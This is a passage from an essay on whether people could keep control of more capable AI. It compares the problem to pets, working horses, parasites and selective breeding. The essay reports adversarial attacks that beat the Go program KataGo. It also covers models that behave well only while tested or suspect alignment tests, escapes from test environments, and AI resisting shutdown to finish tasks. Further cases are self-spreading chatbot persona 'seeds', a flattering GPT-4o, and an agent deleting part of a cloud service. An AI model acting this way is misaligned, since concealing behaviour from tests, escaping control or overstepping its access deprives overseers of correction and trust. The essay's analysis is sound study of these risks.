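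The author also admitted to getting the date and place of domestication wrong, and changed them from about 5,000 years ago in Egypt to 7500 BC in Mesopotamia. After the 2025 studies, neither version looks secure. This has little effect on the argument, which depends only on people having started to care at some point.

Commenters raised neutering as an objection, but it also supports the post's claim that people serve individual cats rather than the spread of cat genes, since a neutered cat can't reproduce. Neutering prevents some diseases and the birth of kittens that nobody would feed. But owners do it partly to stop the yowling and the smell, and they do it without the cat's consent. One commenter doubted that Stone Age wildcats would approve of life in a flat, and another replied that pets have food, medical care and longer lives. People have no good way to find out what cats would prefer,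 which is a problem for any claim that owners give cats what they would want.

Past cruelty is harder to explain as a lack of skill. Crowds in Paris burned cats alive in midsummer bonfires as late as the seventeenth century. They knew that fire hurts cats, and the screaming was part of the entertainment. In Egypt, temple workers bred cats in large numbers and broke the necks of many young ones so that worshippers could buy them as mummies. People later became less willing to enjoy or ignore cats' pain. This willingness changed more than their knowledge of cats did, and better veterinary science doesn't reduce it by itself.

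Chickens and pigs are the biggest difficulty. The post mentions them as animals that evolution made numerous but badly off, to show how well cats have done by comparison. But the same growth in knowledge that led to MRI scans for cats also led to broiler sheds for chickens. Farmers and scientists understand chickens far better than the Egyptians did, and people use much of that knowledge to make chickens grow faster. People kill more than 70 billion of them a year. Greater intelligence made people better at getting what they wanted from each animal, which was company from cats and cheap meat from chickens.

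The post also picks a favorable example in cats, one of the few among dozens of domesticated species whose members often live in comfort and die of old age. One commenter called cats the closest example of what people would like for themselves, but suggested that they succeeded because they "just happened to tickle our baby-circuits". The author accepts that this outcome may have been extremely unlikely. The post contrasts cats with the teacup poodle, which it says would not please Stone Age wolves. Another commenter thought cats may have escaped the poodle's fate through a lucky combination of small things, such as being harder to breed selectively.

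## Could people steer a more capable AI in any of these ways?

Cats could do nothing to make people fond of them before the two began living together. AI developers are better placed, because they choose what their systems learn from and which versions to release. But people might also keep some hold over a more capable AI without its affection. A parasite exploits a weakness in its host, and a crop supplies something the farmer needs. If people became the less capable side, each role would require something different:

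| Role for people | What it requires | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite | A flaw in the AI that people can exploit | The AI finds the flaw or repairs it |
| Crop or working animal | Work that the AI can't get more cheaply elsewhere | A cheaper substitute |
| Pet | An AI that cares about people | The AI stops caring, or cares in a way people would reject |

### A flaw the stronger player can't see

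The best evidence that a weak player can exploit a much stronger one comes from the board game Go. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games but lost to human amateurs.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacking program trained by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it couldn't read the numbers inside the network. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the strict scoring rules for computer Go. Once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

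They then trained a second attacker against the repaired version. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Looking further ahead reduces the losses but doesn't prevent them:

| Steps of look-ahead before each KataGo move | Games the attacker won |
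|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 steps per move. Searching 10 million steps takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

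KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of that defence and two others. They also trained a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | Old attackers | New attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | Won 0 of 50 games against a 2023 version | Won 56% against a May 2024 version |
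| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Won a few per cent at most | Won 42% |
| A different type of neural network | Won 2.5% | Won 78% |

In these tests the new attackers faced programs using 65,536 steps of look-ahead, while the old attackers faced programs using far fewer. The defences therefore made the attack harder, but none stopped it. The attacker that won 42 per cent needed about a quarter as much computing as the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which any novice can learn to defend against.

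Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined two types of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. But they tested the new network on 24 existing games from Wang and colleagues' attacker, so the result doesn't show how well it would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

The Go attacker does much better than the ant fungus on the five questions. Its goal, if we can ascribe one to it, is to win. It responds to every move, and it keeps working when KataGo searches more before each move. Its range is narrow, though, because it can only make KataGo lose. A method that only makes an AI fail is little help to an engineer who wants the AI to design a bridge.

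The attackers also had advantages that people might lack against a more capable AI. They could practise on a fixed copy that didn't learn from its defeats. Even so, as far as Wang and colleagues know, people had used KataGo since 2019 without finding the flaw, and it took a machine to discover it. If a flaw gave developers some control over an AI, a thief who found it could use it too.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes fewer resources than finding it. That would give an advantage to an AI that could retrain itself, much as understanding how the guinea worm spread gave people an advantage over it. KataGo depended on its developer to notice the problem. The dispute about the parasite's role is therefore over whether a more capable system would be able to find and repair its own flaws. KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people at a task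 without being able to do this, but it only plays Go, so it is weak evidence about a system that can read research papers about itself.

### Staying useful, like a horse

Working horses, unlike wheat, have had to compete with a much cheaper replacement, the tractor. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

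Horses had survived earlier inventions that looked just as threatening. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that a horse can pull about 50 times as much weight on a canal as on a road, so some people expected canals to put horses out of work. Instead, cheaper transport led people to move more goods. Railways did destroy some jobs for horses. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

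Tractors and motor vehicles were different because they replaced horses at almost everything, though this took decades. In 1915 a tractor company promised in a booklet that farmers would always need some horses for light jobs. In 1956 about a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least a day's work, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days that year.

Some economists doubt that this could happen to people, because of comparative advantage. Even if one worker is better than another at everything, both can gain if each does the work they are relatively best at. The essay on horses shows how this can fail with a farm that has one horse, one tractor and three acres to plough each day:

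| | Ploughing in a day | Or transport in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles |

If the tractor ploughs all three acres, it has two-fifths of the day left, enough for 20 ton-miles of transport. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has three-fifths of the day left, enough for 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, even though the tractor is better at both jobs. But if 10 ton-miles earn a dollar and the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer does better without it.

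Horses also took up land. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the cropland used to feed horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. A farmer who replaced a horse could use the land that had fed it to grow food for sale. An AI with its own uses for land and electricity might similarly reason that replacing people would free up both.

The AI researcher Katja Grace is more hopeful about trade. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Grace responds to pessimists, who often give the title as the reason AI won't trade with humans. Grace argues that ants could do plenty for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, repairing cracks or leaving the kitchen when asked. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which might cost $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that for about $5 a day such a colony could keep the floor of a small café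 clean, which is cheaper than paying a person to sweep it.

People don't make this deal because they can't explain it to the ants. An AI could explain a deal to people, so Grace thinks the comparison fails on the most important point. The AI also wouldn't need to share all its ideas with people to make one. "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be a simple and useful offer to an ant.

Grace is right that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate, but being able to communicate doesn't guarantee a good deal. A party that controls the food and the land can offer the other side just enough to survive. Grace also accepts that AI will probably eventually be able to do everything people do, and hopes only that people will keep some niche uses for a while. Ants have the advantage here, since they can get into cracks that human hands can't reach. Grace (2026), in *AI*, points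 out that until recently nearly all useful thinking came from human brains, so the supply could grow only slowly. If machines make thinking abundant, people will lose their near-monopoly on the mental work that tractors left to them.

Another proposal, from TeddyW on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people to gut bacteria. TeddyW notes that people feed these bacteria, which help with digestion and may influence hunger through chemical signals. The relationship lasts without bargaining because each side depends on the other. A commenter adds that people are already indispensable to AI, since they supply its power and maintain its hardware, and that the real question is how that could change.

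The bacteria are a better model than the ants for the present, because no data centre could yet run for long without people. But the post also points out that when the bacteria make their host ill, the host takes antibiotics. It proposes either not building an AI that far above people or making sure that no group of people harms the AI enough to provoke such a response. Under the second proposal, people would be adjusting themselves to suit the AI.

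Whether people can stay useful depends on whether machines replace them at nearly everything, as tractors replaced horses, or only at some tasks, as railways did. Robots that could build and repair power stations and chip factories would make the first outcome much more likely. But even if people stayed useful, that would not give them control. Horses were most useful to American farmers when there were 26 million of them, and the farmers still controlled the horses' work.

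By 1956, an animal was safer as a pet than as a worker. Some farmers kept their old horses out of affection after buying a tractor, but according to Csorba, meat plants slaughtered 6 per cent of the horses and mules that left farms in 1940 and 49 per cent in 1956, mostly to make dog and cat food.

### Can developers breed a friendly AI?

The case for hope is strongest here, because developers can shape an AI's dispositions directly. Neither a fungus that infects ants nor a pet cat can rebuild the brain it influences. A modern AI system is a huge network of adjustable numbers. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers so that the system's outputs score better. The scores may come from comparing the outputs with examples, or from ratings by people or other programs. Developers then test the results, retrain versions that misbehave and release the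 ones they prefer.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare this process to domestication. They are responding to Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans. His argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet these conditions, since companies build many versions, keep the successful ones and base new systems on them. Hendrycks says that selection usually produces selfish creatures, so competition between companies will tend to produce selfish AIs.

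Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the three conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Blind selection favours whatever traits get copied most, while a breeder can select against selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI is still domesticated by that test, since people decide which systems to build, copy and withdraw.

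Competition between companies does not necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers want safe flights and regulators investigate crashes, so flying has become much safer. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that companies would cut corners to build cheap reactors. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. But they point out that breeders never understood genes either. Potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident, which is not evidence that the potatoes had become selfish.

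Boudry and Friederich also address the idea that pets and crops have been controlling people all along. They find it gratuitous to say that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears, because the breeders' own taste for floppy ears already explains why the genes were copied. The same objection applies to Harari's claim about wheat.

In this comparison, people are the breeders and the AI is the animal. A breeder has goals, watches what the animals do and corrects them over generations, which is control in the full sense. But Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed an AI to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. AIs that copied themselves without supervision would be feral, like animals that escape and breed on their own, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such AIs could be very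 dangerous.

The argument also doesn't address another way AI could become dangerous. Many researchers think that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help it achieve the goal. Boudry and Friederich treat this idea as beyond the scope of their paper. So even if they are right that training won't make AI selfish, an unselfish system might still resist its developers in order to complete its assigned task.

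#### What a breeder can't see

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters." Darwin was contrasting breeders with nature, which acts on the whole animal. A breeder can select dogs that don't bite while people are watching, but will also select any dogs that bite only when nobody is watching.

Suppose that developers test 1,000 candidate systems. Of these, 800 behave well everywhere, 150 misbehave openly and 50 misbehave only when they aren't in a test. The test removes the 150, and the remaining 850 all appear to behave well. More testing of the same sort wouldn't remove the other 50, which now make up almost 6 per cent of the candidates instead of 5 per cent, and all of the bad systems instead of a quarter.

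A finding from December 2026 suggests that this is a practical problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave the same way outside the test, but the test can't establish that it will.

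Deliberate deception would make testing harder still. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge emerging signs of deception and manipulation by AI systems that their programmers did not explicitly intend. They agree that a selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives, but reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is the point in dispute. They add that natural selection could produce such deception only if it grew over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

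This is a good answer to Hendrycks but a weak one to the general worry, because concealment can arise without selfishness. Farmers' weeding produced weeds that look like wheat, though weeds have no motives. A developer who wants to steer a system needs to know how it will behave outside the tests, whatever the reason for any difference from its behavior in them.

Developers can also look inside an AI, which Darwin's breeders could not do with a dog's mind. In KataGo, Wang and colleagues found a few places in the network where activity differed sharply between positions with a ring of stones and nearly identical positions without one. Training against the attack changed activity at the same places. The trained versions still lost to new attackers, so developers can know roughly where a flaw lies without being able to remove it.

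The dispute is therefore over whether developers can select for how a system behaves when it matters, and not only for how it behaves while they watch. If they can, people have a much better way to steer AI than cats have to steer people. Otherwise, selecting for good behaviour may partly mean selecting for systems that pass tests.

### Cared for, but not in charge

Suppose the breeding worked and a far more capable AI sincerely wanted to serve people. The computer scientist Conitzer asks whether people could then direct it in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of humans who serve ants under different rules.

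| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, because the humans never study disease |
| Anything that satisfies their urge to kill anteaters near ants | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to spear them |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and leave it alone |
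| Only give the ants information | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Act on their discoveries, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ants' surroundings unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth |
| Whatever they think ants would want if ants understood more | A council debates ant preferences, and engineers send some ants into space at close to the speed of light |

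The humans can't save the ants from the fungus if the ants' own ideas limit what they may do. With more freedom, the humans can protect the ants, but the ants no longer direct what happens. The spaceflight is meant to let some ants live long enough to see other colonies develop, but the ants didn't ask for it and couldn't say whether it was a good idea.

Conitzer's standard for alignment is stricter than good care. He wants the humans to do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts, and the ants to have a significant degree of control. A council that decided to maximise the ants' pleasure would mainly be following its own view of what is good for them. The cat post expresses the hope that people are coming to give cats what cats would want on reflection, but people would still be deciding what that was.

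Conitzer acknowledges that the story assumes each kind of alignment is technically possible, and he doesn't claim that the seven cover every option. The story also applies only to an AI as far above people as people are above ants. If the gap were smaller, people might learn enough, with help, to contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer doubts that people could eventually understand everything important, and mentions that they still struggle to grasp quantum theory intuitively a century after physicists developed it.

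People could still have more say than the ants do, because directing someone doesn't always require understanding their methods. A patient who has no idea how a drug works can still control much of the treatment, because they know what getting better feels like, can refuse the drug and can go to another doctor. An ant can do none of this, because nobody can ask it. Grace's point about communication therefore helps people more here than in trade.

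The patient's position depends on being able to judge the result and stop the treatment. If an AI's plan took 50 years to show its effects, or if nobody could switch the AI off, people would be in the ants' position even though they could talk. Dennett's gunner has a similar problem because he can't correct a shell after firing it. Developers who give an AI a kind disposition and then lose the ability to retrain it may get what they wanted if they aimed well, but they no longer control the AI.

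The two sides over Conitzer's argument disagree about whether an AI's most important options would be beyond human judgement. People can easily judge much of what they want from AI afterwards, such as a cure for a disease, but not a plan for the next thousand years. They might therefore direct a very capable AI on tasks whose results they can judge, and have to trust it on the others.

### How many attempts

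The natural examples had a great deal of time, and most of the attempts behind them could fail without ending the process.

| Case | Time | What a failed attempt costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fungi that steer ants | At least 30 million years | One fungus's offspring |
| Farmers and tough-eared wheat | Two or three thousand years | Part of a harvest |
| Breeders and short wheat | About 20 years | Some unwanted plants |
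| Attackers against KataGo | About 2,200 days of work for one graphics processor, shared among many | A lost game |
| AI developers and a new model | Often months | Anything from a bad answer to a system nobody can correct |

The consequences of failure vary most in the last row. In the worm and bird example, nine out of ten worms died without reaching a bird, yet the species did well. That failure rate would be unacceptable with an AI that can prevent people from correcting it. If each new system had a 1 per cent chance of escaping control for good, the chance that none of 100 systems would escape is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, but even a small risk adds up over repeated attempts when one failure is enough to lose control permanently.

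Long experience does not guarantee success either. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of the domestication argument, accepts that thousands of years of breeding have not removed farm animals' instinct for self-preservation. Cattle and pigs still struggle when someone tries to kill them. The article says developers should build AIs without even a hint of that instinct. Developers have the advantage that an AI has no wild ancestor, but language models learn from text written by people, who mostly want to stay alive.

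Unlike breeders, developers can also copy a system exactly and test the copy thousands of times before relying on it. They have been able to try again after most failures so far, including the escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. If the lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, developers may have had thousands of attempts by the time a failure could prevent them from trying again.

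The Go experiments give some reason to doubt this. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked against an early version of KataGo did not work well against later, stronger versions, which had different weaknesses. The researchers could train another attacker because KataGo stayed unchanged while they did it.

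## AI systems described as parasites on people

A weaker program could exploit flaws in KataGo, and software less capable than its users might likewise exploit flaws in people. In this reversed version of the comparison, people are the host, and a chatbot or a social media feed is the parasite. A feed algorithm is much less intelligent than the people who use it. GPT-4o, the chatbot model in most of the cases below, had more factual knowledge than its users but was worse at planning and at learning from experience.

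### The "spiral" personas of 2025

Adele Lopez gave this idea its best-known form in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025). Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with people who seemed to have become psychotic after long conversations with them, and looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. Psychosis turned out to be the exception. More often, a chatbot had taken on a persona, meaning a character with its own name and way of talking, and the user had begun doing things that led to more such personas. A typical case went roughly like this:

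1. In April 2025 a ChatGPT user reports that their AI has "awakened".
2. In May the user introduces it on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot wrote. The user's earlier interests disappear from the account.
3. By June the pair have a project. Many publish "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others make "spores", records that let the same persona start again in a new chat or in another company's model.
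4. By July the chatbot writes almost everything the account posts, including long exchanges with other personas about consciousness and spirals.
5. In August OpenAI retires GPT-4o, many users grieve as if for a friend or lover, and the activity dies down.

Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced the intended sort of persona. Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms the user, and thinks most do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Others looked harmless, and some may have helped their users.

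So many strangers posted such similar things within a few months that the pattern was almost certainly real. It is harder to tell how common it was, because the search could find only people who posted publicly. It missed anyone who kept a persona private and anyone who tried a seed and lost interest. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so even 1,900 genuine cases would have been one user in 100,000.

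The causes are also uncertain. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group. People interested in mysticism may post more about mystical chatbots. One commenter suspected that users had an inflated sense of their own importance before they used the chatbot, whereas Lopez thought the chatbot had caused it. Settling this would require transcripts of the original conversations, and Lopez found few of them.

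Another commenter objected to the word "parasite". The personas claimed to be conscious beings in trouble, and someone who believed them might post strange text on Reddit out of kindness. The commenter wrote that leaving this out was like describing Christianity by its buildings and the style of its scripture without mentioning that Christians believe it. Lopez answered that a willing host can still have a parasite, since an ant infected with the zombie fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling.

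Lopez is right that willingness doesn't affect who gains and who loses, but it does affect how the steering works and how it can end. These users acted on a belief and often stopped when they lost it, whereas a mouse with *Toxoplasma* can't stop being careless by changing its mind. According to Lopez, users usually recovered because of a lie too blatant to ignore. Like the guinea worm, the personas depended on people not understanding what they were helping to spread.

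### What would be reproducing

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) considers what biologists would expect to happen if the comparison is right. They would first need to know what reproduces. According to the essay, the parasite is a pattern of information that can live in both people and language models. Dawkins called an idea that spreads and evolves in this way a "meme". The essay treats the persona, which seems the obvious candidate, as a symptom.

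A persona's kindness is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe. If users work harder to keep a persona going when it is affectionate or seems distressed that chats have to end, patterns that produce such personas would spread. They would spread even if the persona deceived no one and spreading them ruined the users' lives.

Parasites face a trade-off. One that takes more from its host can reproduce faster, but it may kill the host before it spreads. How much harm a parasite can afford to do depends on how it travels, and the essay applies this to four routes:

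| How the pattern spreads | What the user must do | Harm that selection would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Keep coming back for months | Low |
| Posts on Reddit or Discord | Stay well enough to post and persuade | Higher |
| Text that later models learn from | Upload it once | Very high |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | Any amount, though selection may not favour harm |

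The essay predicted that personas would divide into distinct types suited to different routes of transmission. If they still all looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. The essay also predicted that the spirals and alchemical symbols would change more easily than habits that help a pattern spread, such as publishing seeds. Three parasitologists read the essay and found it broadly sensible as parasitology, but that doesn't show that chatbots fit the theory.

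Several commenters doubted that these AI parasites evolve by natural selection. One pointed out that language models change through training and that companies copy them without errors, so natural selection has no mutations to act on. This objection is good if the models are what evolves, but weaker if the seeds are, because people and chatbots can rewrite a seed each time they pass it on. Another commenter said that an AI could design a persuasive message directly instead of waiting for selection. The essay's author replied that many human customs, such as ways of preparing food, spread because they worked, not because anyone knew why. AI memes might evolve similarly, with a little reasoning and a lot of trial and error.

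One commenter proposed a simpler explanation that involves no parasite. Training rewards a chatbot for responses that people like, and some people love vaguely spiritual talk, so the model learns to lead receptive users towards it. The commenter considered the seeds and spores incidental, and noted that new cases seemed to stop forming on a large scale once GPT-4o was gone. A parasite that moved easily between models should have survived GPT-4o's removal. The training explanation fits the timing better, but it doesn't explain why seeds worked on ChatGPT 5. A comment on the original report suggests that both explanations could be partly right, because many models may already be able to fall into this style and a seed merely triggers it.

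### Smartphones and the companies behind them

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argued in 2025 that phones can be parasites too, even though they don't make copies of themselves. In *The six-legged smart phone*, published in Open Forum, they say the relationship began as a mutualism, because phones helped people find their way and keep in touch. They say some of the most popular apps then came to benefit their makers and advertisers more than their users, who suffered lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders.

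Brown and Brooks look to reef fish for a remedy. When a cleaner fish bites the fish it is cleaning, that fish may chase it or stop visiting. Phone users could respond in the same way only if they noticed that an app was exploiting them and then withdrew from it. But companies don't disclose the tricks they use to hold attention, and people who need a phone to reach their bank can't easily put it away. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice isn't enough, and favour collective measures such as Australia's social media ban for children.

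The biological definition of a parasite fits phones badly, as it did pets, because the listed harms are to people's wellbeing, not their survival or reproduction. The phone doesn't gain anything either. Brown seems to accept this in the ANU interview *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, which describes the problem as one between users and the companies competing for their attention. Phones are therefore more like the grain that helped officials in early states control farmers. People are also locked in to using phones when they need one to reach their bank.

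### What X's feed did to its users

The effects of feed algorithms, which choose and order the posts each person sees, are easier to measure because researchers can assign them at random. In a 2023 experiment described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Each person used either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.

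About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not switch. Those who switched were also less likely to view Ukraine's president positively, and more likely to keep using X at least as much as before. The algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

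Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm changes whom people follow. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Even in chronological order, their feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This might also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, found no political effects.

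People who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways, which could explain some of the asymmetry. The effects were also modest and were measured on one platform during one summer. But random assignment makes this much better evidence of steering than Reddit posts can be.

### The five questions for a chatbot and a feed

| | GPT-4o persona | X's feed algorithm |
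|---|---|---|
| Goal | Doubtful, since personas spread by several routes but users often wanted them to | Yes, engagement, but the company chose it |
| Feedback | Responds to each message, but depends on the user for news of what happened next | Responds to what people click, like and share |
| Range | Very wide for a few people, including their interests and relationships | What people read and whom they follow |
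| Resistance | Fails if the user stops writing | Fails if the user leaves, but followed accounts remain after a change of feed |
| Who benefits | The company, and sometimes the user | The company, and sometimes the user |

The feed comes close to controlling what people look at, because it has a target, measures the results and adjusts. Its effect on opinions about Ukraine looks more like influence, because nobody has shown that the algorithm has a target for those opinions or measures whether they change.

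The company could have such a target even if the software doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study that found the algorithm favoured right-wing posts when Twitter introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. The political tilt could therefore be a side effect of promoting posts that get a strong reaction. If managers did adjust the feed to change opinions and then measured the change, they would be the controllers, using the algorithm as a tool.

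OpenAI's interests explain only part of the chatbot case. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an AI-assisted post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the company released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 despite a warning from its safety team, and that people who tested it had come back more often. If so, OpenAI's wish to keep users coming back could explain the flattery, but not the seeds, some of which helped users move to rival products.

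OpenAI also acted against the personas' interests, if they had any, by retiring GPT-4o in August. Users who were attached to the model campaigned for its return and got it back within days. Lopez wonders whether this was more than luck, but the model didn't need a plan to benefit from its users' attachment, just as pets don't need one to benefit from their owners'.

### Losing control to weak software

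Critics of Hinton cite parasites to show that intelligence doesn't decide who is in charge. If they are right, people have less reason to fear an AI for being more intelligent than they are, but they also can't assume that a less intelligent one is safe. Someone who says that a fungus controls an ant can't dismiss a feed algorithm as too stupid to control anyone. A stricter definition of control might exclude the algorithm's effect on opinions, but it would probably exclude the fungus's effect on the ant too.

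Chin and colleagues reach the same conclusion without comparing AI to parasites. If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, software can reduce people's control by interfering with anything they need to do so. People have already lost some control this way, without the software taking charge of anything. Some people have developed psychosis after long use of chatbots and pursued goals they could never reach. Doctors who regularly used AI to help with bowel examinations became worse at finding precancerous growths. In December 2025, an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours.

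A defender of Hinton can reply that such harms are easier to notice and reverse than a takeover by a more capable AI. Some have been easy to reverse. The payments company Klarna cut its staff and credited chatbots, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o because the model ran only on computers the company controlled. Chin and colleagues say that people often regain control once they fix whatever failed. Feed algorithms do nothing to stop engineers from changing them, unlike the system Hinton fears, which would talk the engineers out of it.

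But withdrawing the software doesn't always undo its effects. The people who stopped using X's algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to. OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to kill themselves. Lopez expects the personas to persist in open models, which no company can recall, and some users have published manifestos so that later models will learn from them.

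The claim that these harms are easy to notice is even weaker. Researchers needed a randomised experiment with almost 5,000 people to detect the effect of X's feed. A user whose view of the Trump investigations changed that summer would have had little reason to suspect that the order of the posts was responsible.
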